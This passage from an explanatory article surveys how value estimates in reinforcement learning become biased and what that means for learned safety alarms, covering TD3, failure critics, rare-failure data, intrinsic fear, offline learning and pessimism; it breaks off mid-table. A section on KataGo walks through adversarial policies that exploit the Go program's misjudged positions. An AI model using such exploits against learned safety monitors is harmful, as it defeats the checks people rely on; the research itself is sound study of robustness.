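1. The actor proposes an action for the next state, and the method adds a little random noise to it.
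2. Both critics estimate the value of that action.
3. The lower estimate goes into the target, r + γ min(Q₁, Q₂).
4. Both critics move towards this same target.

If the two errors are independent and uniform between −e and e, the lower one averages −e/3. An action with e = 0.1 loses 0.03 and one with e = 1 loses 0.33, so the method penalizes actions whose estimates are noisy. The same idea extends to ensembles of more than two critics. In the shortcut example, the methods compare as follows:

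| How the robot values the next state | Average result |
|---|---|
| Highest estimate from one critic | 1.08 |
| One critic chooses, another scores | 0.96 |
| One critic chooses, the lower of two scores counts | 0.95 |
| True value of the best path | 1.00 |

Fujimoto and colleagues also removed the minimum from TD3 while keeping its other parts. The average returns show how much difference it made:

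| Simulated robot | With the minimum | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

Taking the minimum estimate helped greatly on three robots and hurt slightly on the fourth. It can make estimates too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far less harmful than overestimation. Underestimates spread less because a policy avoids actions with low estimates. But an alarm based on these estimates can give more false alarms when they underestimate reward.

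Xue, Kudenko and Khosla (2026), in *Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning*, object that nothing limits how far taking the minimum can lower the estimates. They remove both the maximum and the minimum from the targets. Their agent learns V from the states it reaches and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for both V and Q. On ten Atari games, it matched or beat DQN, Double DQN and a version that takes the minimum. But it still chooses the actions with the highest Q-values, so it can still favor overestimated ones.

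### In a failure critic, the error makes danger look smaller

A failure critic estimates something the agent wants to keep low, so the bias has the opposite sign:

E[ minₐ Q̂_cost(a) ] ≤ minₐ Q_cost(a)

Suppose nine actions each have a true failure risk of 0.30, and the critic's errors are independent and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The lowest of the nine estimates averages 0.22. An alarm that sounds when this lowest estimate reaches 0.25 would usually stay off, even though every action's true risk is above 0.25. Bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier states, making them look safer than they are too.

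This can also happen to an agent that doesn't minimize risk, such as one that takes the most rewarding action whose estimated risk is below 0.25. Each of the nine dangerous actions has a 25% chance of falling below that limit, because its error must be below −0.05. The limit therefore blocks each one 75% of the time, but if the errors are independent, the chance that it lets at least one through is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%.

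The reversed sign also matters when a designer uses two critics. Taking the lower of two estimates is cautious when they estimate reward but optimistic when they estimate risk. For one action with a true risk of 0.30 and the same noise, the lower estimate averages 0.27 and the higher one 0.33. A programmer who reuses TD3's critic to estimate the risk of failure must change the minimum to a maximum. The minimum is still cautious for a critic that estimates the chance of success, such as the one Fontanari and colleagues trained.

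*Safe reinforcement learning* usually means maximizing reward while keeping a total cost, such as the number of steps spent in a hazard, below a limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a common approach that penalizes the agent for cost and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the agent did poorly at staying below the limit. The paper proposes replacing the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate that allows for the critic's uncertainty. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still name biased cost estimates as a cause of agents exceeding the limit.

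### Checking cost estimates against real costs

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the error directly for two established methods. CPO restricts how far each update can change the policy. PID Lagrangian adjusts the penalty on cost according to how far the agent is over the limit, how long it has been over and how fast its cost is rising. For a range of states, they compared the critic's estimate with the true discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently underestimated cost in several environments. The paper plots the gap over training but doesn't report its average size.

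The estimates were clearly too low, but the cause is less certain. Gao and colleagues attribute the error to minimizing over noisy costs. However, CPO and PID Lagrangian normally train their cost critics on the current policy's own runs, with no minimum in the target. The estimates could also be too low because the critic starts near zero and takes time to catch up with the true costs.

Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It adds a surcharge to the cost of any state that resembles them:

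surcharge = √( Σᵢ ξ / (dᵢ² + ξ) )

Here dᵢ is the distance from the current state to the *i*-th of its ten nearest neighbours in memory, and ξ is 0.001. Before rescaling, the surcharge is about 3.2 if all ten neighbours are identical to the current state, 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1, and 0.10 if they are all at a distance of 1. The target for the cost critic becomes

c + β · surcharge + γ Q_cost(s′,a′)

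The weight β goes up when the critic's estimates are below the costs observed in recent runs and down when the estimates are above them. It also shrinks as training proceeds, so the surcharge eventually disappears.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a simulated robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. They trained each method for 10 million steps and repeated every run with six random seeds. MICE's estimates came close to the true costs. It greatly reduced violations in the navigation tasks and had none during training in the speed-limit tasks, with rewards similar to or better than those of most rival methods. These results also appear only as curves. A violation here means an average cost above the cost limit, which was 25 in the main experiments, so an agent with no violations may still have done unsafe things.

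Two further comparisons suggest that where the surcharge applies matters. Replacing it with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises the estimates for both safe and dangerous states, so it doesn't help the agent tell them apart. On two navigation tasks, the researchers also tried taking the higher of two cost estimates. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which they attribute to the two critics making similar errors. MICE's estimates were closer to the true costs.

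However, MICE's memory holds only dangers that the agent has already met, so it doesn't help with new kinds of hazard. The proof that its estimates converge to the true costs assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which an agent that avoids danger will not do. Raising cost estimates can also make an agent too cautious. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues warn in *Safe But Not Sorry* that existing methods for safe exploration often have this effect.

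A critic used only as an alarm, never to choose actions, can avoid much of this bias. Its designers can train it on runs of the finished policy, with targets computed from the actions the agent actually took. Its errors then don't influence the choices it scores, as with the second set of values in double Q-learning. Training it still requires enough examples of failure, which a good policy rarely produces.

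## Why dangerous states supply so little training data

As an agent improves, it fails less often, so its critic has fewer failures to learn from. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this problem in self-driving cars, where each gain in safety makes the next one harder to learn. The problem affects both reward critics and failure critics, and it is worst for the reliable agents that people are most likely to leave unwatched.

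### How many episodes it takes to see a failure

If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in N episodes is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Np)

For an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes, this gives:

| Episodes | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 200,000 | 2 | 14% |
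| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |

Confidence that the failure rate is below ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε episodes, or about 3/ε without a failure for 95% confidence. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To be reasonably sure that the car is worth deploying, the company would have to test it for at least 100 million miles.

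A critic needs far more than one failure to learn from. A failure rate estimated from k failures has a relative error of about 1/√k, so reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 failures, or 10 million episodes for the agent in the table. Those episodes give only an average failure rate for the whole environment, whereas a critic has to distinguish between states.

Rare failures also make each training step noisier. At each step, a network averages the weight changes that the examples in a batch would produce. Liu and Feng consider the case where ordinary examples contribute nothing to this average in the long run but still add noise to each batch. If a fraction p of the examples are critical, they prove that the variance of the average is at least 1/p times what it would be if the ordinary examples' contributions were set to zero. With one critical example in 1,000, the variance is at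 least 1,000 times as large. The proof assumes that critical and ordinary examples affect the weights equally strongly, which is most plausible early in training. Liu and Feng add that standard remedies for unbalanced data handle ratios up to about 1,000 to 1, while the ratios in safety-critical perception for cars often exceed a million to 1.

### How a network forgets its failures

Many agents learn from a replay memory, a store of past experience from which the training program draws random batches. When the memory is full, new experience replaces the oldest. Suppose it holds 1,000 episodes. An agent that fails once in 10 episodes has about 100 failures in memory, and one that fails once in 1,000 has about one. If the agent fails once in 100,000 episodes, the memory contains no failures 99% of the time.

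*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) argues that the agent then forgets what it had learned about disaster. A table of values would not have this problem, because changing one entry leaves the others alone. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training on safe states can overwrite its estimates for dangerous ones. A larger memory only delays the forgetting. Even if the agent keeps everything and samples it evenly, failures make up an ever smaller share of the data. A huge penalty for failing doesn't help either once no example in the memory contains it.

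They built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right each turn, plus some random noise. The reward equals the player's position, but passing either end means falling off and ending the episode. A good policy only needs to always turn back beyond some point. DQN found a good policy quickly, but as training continued, it collapsed into always moving right, off the edge. Its Q-values near the edge had come to favour the fatal move. In Cart-Pole, DQN kept dropping the pole at a constant rate however long it trained.

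Both are toy problems, but a larger one shows a similar pattern. Uesato and colleagues trained an agent to keep a simulated humanoid standing. They saved 50 versions of it, evenly spaced over most of its training, and ran each for 160,000 episodes. Reliability did not rise steadily, and the last version was not a safe choice. They attribute this to how rarely the agent failed during training. Forgetting could produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

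### Intrinsic fear

The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose is a second network, the fear model, with its own memory of failures:

1. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, store the last k states in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. The number k is the *fear radius*.
2. Train the fear model F to tell the two apart, drawing half of each batch from each buffer.
3. Subtract the fear model's output, multiplied by a *fear factor* λ, from the agent's Q-learning target, which becomes r + maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′).

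The danger buffer can keep every entry because catastrophes are rare. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40, so a fear reading of 0.5 gave the agent a penalty of 20 points, about 20 times the most it could earn in one turn.

With the fear model, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. Agents with the model also did far better in Cart-Pole and earned more reward in all three Atari games tested. They lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as agents without it, perhaps because they could score more points by sacrificing lives.

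Results depended heavily on the fear radius. With a short radius in Cart-Pole, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave readings between 0.1 and 0.5 in less urgent states. The researchers settled on a radius of 20. Replaying catastrophes more often without a fear model was no better than plain DQN, so agents apparently learn little about the approach to a catastrophe from more copies of its final moment.

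The method assumes that somebody can recognize a catastrophe after it has happened, and that the best policy rarely goes near one. If that policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty lowers its average reward by at most λε. This loss is negligible for a robot with no reason to approach a ledge, but not for a window-cleaning robot that has to work near one.

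An alarm built from such a model needs a carefully chosen threshold, because half of the training examples are dangerous but very few real states are. Suppose one state in 1,000 is dangerous. Even if the model fits its training data perfectly, an output of 0.5 then means a real risk of 0.1%, and an output of 0.99 means about 9%. The model still ranks the states correctly. The danger buffer can also go out of date. If the agent often fell from a bridge early in training, the bridge stays in the buffer after the agent has learned to cross it, and may keep causing false alarms.

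Separate buffers are now common practice, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026). The paper's failure critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up for the next H steps. A fixed share of every training batch comes from the unsafe buffer, and unsafe examples count for less the further they are from the failure. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps the critic was harder to train and tended to be too cautious. The experiments varied the horizon but kept the buffers, so they do not show how much the buffers helped. Work on hospital records uses a related remedy, oversampling the patients who died.

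### Learning from weaker agents

Earlier versions of an agent are another source of failure examples. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after about 300,000 episodes of training. Testing it on another 300,000 random episodes would still leave a 6.5% chance of seeing no fall. Earlier versions fell much more often, and those falls had already been recorded.

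The researchers used these records to train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and how far the agent had trained. The starting condition is a pose in the humanoid task and the shape of the track in a second task, simulated driving. The predictor is in effect an undiscounted failure critic that scores only the start of an episode. To find a failure, the researchers drew 10,000 random poses, or 1,000 tracks, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives medians over five agents.

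| Episodes needed to find one failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the predictor cut the search from 77 hours to six minutes, though training it took another 70 minutes. Rerunning the starting poses that had caused falls in training took a median of 10,000 episodes, and for one of the five agents, none of those poses caused a fall again. The predictor did better because it generalized to new poses.

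The same predictor can help measure how often an agent fails, if the tester corrects for the biased choice of starting conditions. Suppose one pose in 1,000 is awkward, and the agent falls from 1% of awkward poses and never from others. The true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester who picks awkward poses half the time sees a fall every 200 episodes on average. That is 500 times too often, so each fall counts as 1/500 of a fall, and the estimate again comes to 1 in 100,000. With this kind of correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing, to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% confidence. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) extends the idea to choices made state by state during an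 episode.

This assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the ideal case, the risk of failure is the difficulty of the starting condition multiplied by the weakness of the agent. A version that fails once in 100 episodes then provides 1,000 times as many examples of hard conditions as one that fails once in 100,000. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method breaks down if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Their accurate estimates of the failure rate suggest that the predictor missed no large class of failures in these two tasks. But each agent's task stayed the same throughout training. A robot that learns to run after learning to walk can fall at speeds its earlier versions never reached.

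An alarm also needs a more accurate predictor than a search does. A search uses only the ranking of starting conditions, so an error in the agent's overall failure rate doesn't affect it. But an alarm with a fixed threshold also depends on the predicted level of risk, which a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates.

### Collecting failures and near misses on purpose

Near misses are more common than failures and show much of the same danger. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that learning from road crashes alone is statistically inefficient, and that high-risk near misses clarify the boundary between safe and unsafe without extra crash data. Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that combining near misses with crashes in the training data made self-driving algorithms up to 90% safer, which is a best case rather than an average.

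A learned risk score can steer data collection towards the failures that remain. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict from a scenario whether the current policy would fail, and used it to choose scenarios for further training. On two simulated tasks, stacking cubes and inserting pegs while outside forces pushed the robot, the policy failed 2.34% of the time after 12 rounds, compared with 3.36% when the training scenarios were chosen at random.

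The specially trained policy gets less practice with ordinary cases. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, it failed more often on its own than the original policy did, 2.13% against 1.87%. The failure rate fell to 1.40% only when the risk score determined which policy to use.

He and colleagues show the trade-off more directly by training a simple classifier on two sets of equal size, each with ten critical examples for every 100 ordinary ones. One set took its critical examples from ten regions and its ordinary ones from one, and the other did the reverse. The set with varied critical examples raised accuracy in the nine critical regions missing from the other set from 45.4% to 77.2%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 92.4% to 70.8%. An alarm with the same trade-off would catch more dangers, but most of its new errors would be false alarms. Because of the base-rate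 effect, these could easily outnumber the correct warnings.

### Sampling the edge of safety

The most informative states may be those from which an agent can only just escape. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) generates such states for a car on an oval race track. Its value function is the smallest clearance from the track edge over the next few seconds, assuming the best possible driving, rather than a sum of rewards. A value of zero therefore marks the boundary between safe states and dead ends. A car two metres from the edge might have a value of 2 at low speed and a negative value if it is entering a bend too fast.

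The network learns this function from an equation that the true values satisfy, checked at states the programmers choose. The programmers don't have to wait for crashes, but uniformly chosen states rarely lie on paths that only just stay on the track. Dallas and colleagues find those paths by running the equations of motion backwards from points where the car touches the track edge while moving parallel to it. They get the steering and acceleration at each moment from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory. They then use sideways shifts of up to 10 cm to get examples on both sides of these paths.

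In every comparison, 40% of the training states came from inside the safe region. The other 60% came either from these paths or from uniform sampling of the boundary.

| Network and training | Failure rate, uniform | Failure rate, boundary paths |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 30,000 epochs | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Three layers, 30,000 epochs | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Three layers, 70,000 epochs, looking 4.5 s ahead | 0.35 | 0.16 |
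| Three layers, 70,000 epochs, looking 6 s ahead | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Longer training narrowed the advantage and brought the failure rate down to 0.08. Boundary sampling therefore mainly saves training effort, and it helps most when the network is small or has to predict far ahead. In the plotted example, uniform sampling produced a safe region that was too large, so the network classed some dead-ends as safe, and an alarm based on it would miss them. That region was compared with one from another learned network, which was larger and had much more training.

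In a test with a real car, the learned values corrected the driver's steering and power, and the car stayed on the track. In one turn the driver steered too little, and in a simulation using the driver's uncorrected inputs, the car left the track.

This method needs the equations of motion, which many agents don't have. An agent that learns only from its own runs gets data only on the actions its policy tries, and a cautious policy tries few. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a failure critic trained on the actions of a policy that only avoids danger. In use, the critic had to evaluate task actions, such as dragging a bag along a table, that were rare or absent in its training data.

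## Value estimates in states and actions the agent has never seen

A neural network returns a number for any input, including states and actions absent from its training data, and the number alone does not show that it is a guess. The error in such a guess is called extrapolation error. It can go in either direction, but the usual training methods tend to produce overestimates.

### How a guess gets into the training targets

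Suppose a robot learns from recordings in which it always crosses a walkway slowly. On the last stretch, walking is worth 1. Running there would send the robot over the edge, which is worth −10, but no recording shows it. Training goes wrong as follows:

1. The program takes a recorded step in which the robot walked onto the last stretch and got a reward of 0. The target for this step is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), so the program needs the critic's estimate for every action on the last stretch, including running.
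2. Running paid off in other places, so the critic returns 3 for it.
3. The maximum selects this 3 over the correct 1. With γ = 0.9, the target is 2.7 when it should be 0.9. A guess below 1 would have had no effect.
4. No recording shows what happens when the robot runs there, so no later update corrects the 3.

The critic's estimate for the last stretch is now 3, so an alarm for low values stays off just before the fall. Step 3 resembles maximization bias, but more data of the same kind would not help. Ten thousand more slow crossings would make the estimate for walking more precise but give no evidence about running.

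The error can also grow without limit. Suppose the walkway never ends and each slow step earns 1 point, so that walking for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose too that the critic's estimate for running is always 20% above its estimate for walking, because the same weights produce both. Each update then replaces the old estimate for walking with

1 + 0.9 × 1.2 × (old estimate) = 1 + 1.08 × (old estimate)

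The estimate starts at zero and rises to 1, 2.08 and 3.25 over the first three updates. It passes the true value on the eighth update and reaches about 570 after 50 updates and 27,500 after 100. If the target included only walking, the factor would be 0.9 instead of 1.08, and the estimate would settle at 10.

An agent that learns only from recordings never has the fall that would correct its estimate.

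### Agents that learn from a fixed set of data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named extrapolation error and showed how much damage it does. They used DDPG, a standard method with an actor and a single critic, to train agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agents learned from data that other DDPG agents had collected and never acted in the simulator during training.

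| Source of the data | Result for the agent that learned from it |
|---|---|
| 1 million steps of another agent's training, with a lot of random noise in its actions | Unstable value estimates and poor performance |
| Another agent's training, shared step by step while it happened | Much worse than the other agent in every trial, with diverging value estimates |
| 1 million steps by a trained expert | Rapidly diverging value estimates and a failure to learn |

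The shared training is the most informative of the three. Both agents used the same method and data, and the only difference was that one of them chose the actions. That agent's value estimates stayed stable. With the expert's data, the learner soon switched to actions the expert had not taken, because the critic overestimated their value. An alarm built from recordings of skilled operators would start from the same kind of data.

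Fujimoto and colleagues identify two causes besides missing data. A small number of recordings can misrepresent how likely an outcome is. If a robot crossed a wet floor twice without slipping, the probability of slipping in the data is zero. A network also fits the most common recorded steps most closely, so its estimates can be poor for steps that are rare in the recordings but common under the new policy.

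Their remedy, BCQ, takes the maximum over a limited set of actions. A second network learns to propose actions like those recorded in similar states, a third adjusts them slightly, and the agent picks the one with the highest Q-value. In every task, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data, and its value estimates stayed stable. When trained on 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, it did much better than that noisy expert. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the methods with the best scores on Atari games also had stable value estimates. The other main remedy, conservative training, lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions.

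Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, with a separate estimate for each state-action pair, a policy's values are free of extrapolation error, whatever the rewards, if and only if the policy keeps to pairs in the recorded data. This guarantee does not cover an alarm used on states outside that data.

### How KataGo misjudged games it was losing

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program when the research below began, has a network that proposes moves and estimates its chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations and uses the same network to score the positions it reaches. The amount of search is counted in visits, roughly the number of positions examined.

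KataGo learns to estimate its chance of winning from the results of games against itself. Since those are real results, bootstrapping can't explain its errors.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its weights. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passes stopped this attack.

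The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected version and found a deeper fault. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that forms a ring, then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

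In the games it lost this way, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. An alarm for low or falling values would have gone off too late to save the stones. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. Its network had trained on such games, which suggests that the danger was detectable from the board and that KataGo lacked the training to detect it.

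These win rates show that a value estimate can be good enough for superhuman play and still be confidently wrong about a whole class of positions. They do not measure how often KataGo misjudges an ordinary game, because the adversary steered towards the positions that KataGo misjudged.

More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at 1 million visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times the original search and takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The extra search made KataGo's judgement of the decisive positions more accurate. But search still depends on the network's scores for the positions it reaches, and the network can score a ring as safe in all of them until the capture is very close.

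### What retraining achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits by using the ring in a slightly different way.

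In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks, which had trained on more of these positions, and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the result. For the second, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo therefore learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

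| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by the newest adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries differ from row to row and had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the December 2023 network lost 27% of its games at 65,536 visits. The May 2024 network had trained on more ring positions but lost twice as often at that setting, against a newer adversary.

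All the adversaries in the table use a ring, varying its size, its location and the stones inside it in ways that hardly matter to a human player. After nine rounds, the defended network lost a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against, but its skill did not carry over to new variants. Training the adversary that won 42% took about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defended network. The researchers also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attack worked in 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but less well against deeper search.

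The vision transformer result suggests that the convolutional design is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may never have to learn to judge a ring.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results for a network that mixes the two designs. Starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original adversary won 24% of 720 games against it, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network of the same depth. The mixed network also predicted much more accurately which player would end up owning the stones in the ring. But the adversary had not been retrained against the new network. Every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against old adversaries and then lost to new ones.

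No published Go network appears to reliably beat an adversary trained specifically against it. Attacks now take more resources and succeed less often against deep search, so retraining has reduced the problem without removing it. Similarly, adding examples of a known failure to an alarm's training data may not cover even close variants of that failure.

### Learning without ever entering danger

KataGo could lose training games without harm, but some robots would have to learn without a single accident. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) study agents that must avoid unsafe states even during training. Such an agent collects its data with a *behaviour policy*, which may be a hand-written controller or a policy learned from safe recordings. This policy acts randomly enough to explore, but the method assumes that it stays in safe states.

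The researchers first tested this on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Ordinary Q-learning and their own method used the same behaviour policy, and neither agent ever entered a hole. The estimates for moves into holes therefore stayed at their starting value of zero. In the standard game a fall earns nothing, so zero happens to be right, but if a fall carried a 10-point penalty, zero would be a large overestimate.

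Ordinary Q-learning gave fairly uniform values to the safe squares near holes, and Lim and colleagues describe these values as overestimates. Their method gave those squares lower values, and its values rose smoothly along safe paths to the goal. They show this in coloured maps, without true values for comparison. If the ice is not slippery, a square beside a hole is worth as much to a perfect agent as any other square at the same distance from the goal. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from the new method's caution.

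The new method replaces the maximum in the target with an average that depends on how likely the behaviour policy is to take each action:

r + γλ ln( Σₐ′ π_b(a′|s′) · exp(Q(s′,a′)/λ) )

Here π_b(a′|s′) is the probability of action a′ under the behaviour policy, with a small amount added so that it is never zero. The setting λ controls how strongly the target favours the behaviour policy. Suppose that on the last stretch of the walkway, the behaviour policy walks with probability 0.99 and runs with probability 0.01. The critic correctly values walking at 1 but wrongly values running at 3. The ordinary maximum is 3. With λ = 1, the new expression gives ln(0.99e¹ + 0.01e³) ≈ 1.06, close to the correct value. With λ = 0.1 it gives about 2.54, so most of the error remains if λ is too small.

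In the pole-balancing task Cart-Pole, Lim and colleagues compared value estimates with the returns the learned policies achieved. Their method's estimates were close in four of six settings, while other methods often gave values that were too low, too high or nearly constant. In the other two settings, the agent could apply any force within a range and had to learn its behaviour policy from recordings. There the estimates were inaccurate and the agent performed poorly, probably because the learned behaviour policy was inaccurate.

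Accurate estimates along the agent's own path do not show that the critic can identify hazards. The method works by keeping the agent close to the behaviour policy, and the knowledge of which states are dangerous comes from whoever designed that policy or selected the safe recordings.

### Asking people about hypothetical behaviour

A model can nevertheless learn to recognize unsafe states that the agent has never entered. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, did this with a method called ReQueST:

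1. Train a model of how the environment behaves, using recorded movements.
2. Use it to generate hypothetical behaviour of four kinds: behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, behaviour with a very high predicted reward, behaviour with a very low one, and behaviour unlike anything labelled so far.
3. Ask a user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward model on the labels, and repeat.

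In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. During training it started in the corner opposite the trap and rarely came near it. In the test it started beside the trap. ReQueST's reward model classified all the unsafe states correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which used labels only for states the agent had visited, identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

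The labels supplied the missing information, and the generated behaviour made it possible to ask for them. The "user" was a program that read the labels from the true reward function, so it never made a mistake. Each state in this test was a pair of coordinates, which made it easy to generate positions inside the trap. Reddy and colleagues had also designed the task so that the method would work best when its hypothetical paths did not have to be physically possible. The reward model only predicts whether a state is unsafe now. To foresee danger, the agent has to plan ahead with the model of the environment, and this planning partly serves the purpose of a value function.

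*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with real people. The agent saw a simulated arena through a camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Contractors carefully explored the arena for 160 hours to provide data for the environment model. One contractor then spent 10 hours rating generated video clips, giving negative ratings to moments near the edge.

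Training this way led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and the falls that did happen were all mistakes by the contractors while exploring. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge, but it then collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent collected two. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and collected new ratings, the agent was about as safe as before. The model of the environment did not need examples of falling, because people could mark the approach to the edge as bad.

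That works only if people can recognize danger and see it coming. The researchers give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where almost nothing separates a safe state from an unsafe one. They suggest training the model of the environment on plastic cups, in the hope that the model generalizes.

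## Lowering value estimates where data are thin

*Offline reinforcement learning* is learning from a fixed set of recordings. One of the main remedies for its overestimates is pessimism, which means lowering value estimates where data are thin. An unfamiliar hazard then no longer looks attractive just because the network overestimated its value, so pessimism should reduce missed dangers. But it also lowers the value estimates of unfamiliar places that are safe.

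### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed a method called pessimistic value iteration. It applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards between 0 and 1, and it works backwards from the last step:

1. For each state and action, estimate from the data the reward plus the value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s,a), which is larger where the data are thinner.
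3. If the result lies outside the range of possible returns, move it to the nearest end of that range.
4. Pick the action with the highest result, and use that result as V(s).

The first two steps give the penalized Bellman update:

Q̂(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + Ê[ V̂(s′) ] − Γ(s,a)

Pessimistic methods subtract a term for uncertainty, but agents that can explore often add one of the same form, which sends them towards whatever they know least about.

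When the program can count visits, the penalty is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the data contain that action in that state, and β sets the scale. Suppose a robot at a fork gets a reward of 1 if its next move succeeds and 0 if it falls. The estimate is the number of successes divided by N + 1, as if each option had one extra failure. With β = 1, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Recorded tries | Successes | Estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
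|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main path | 99 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
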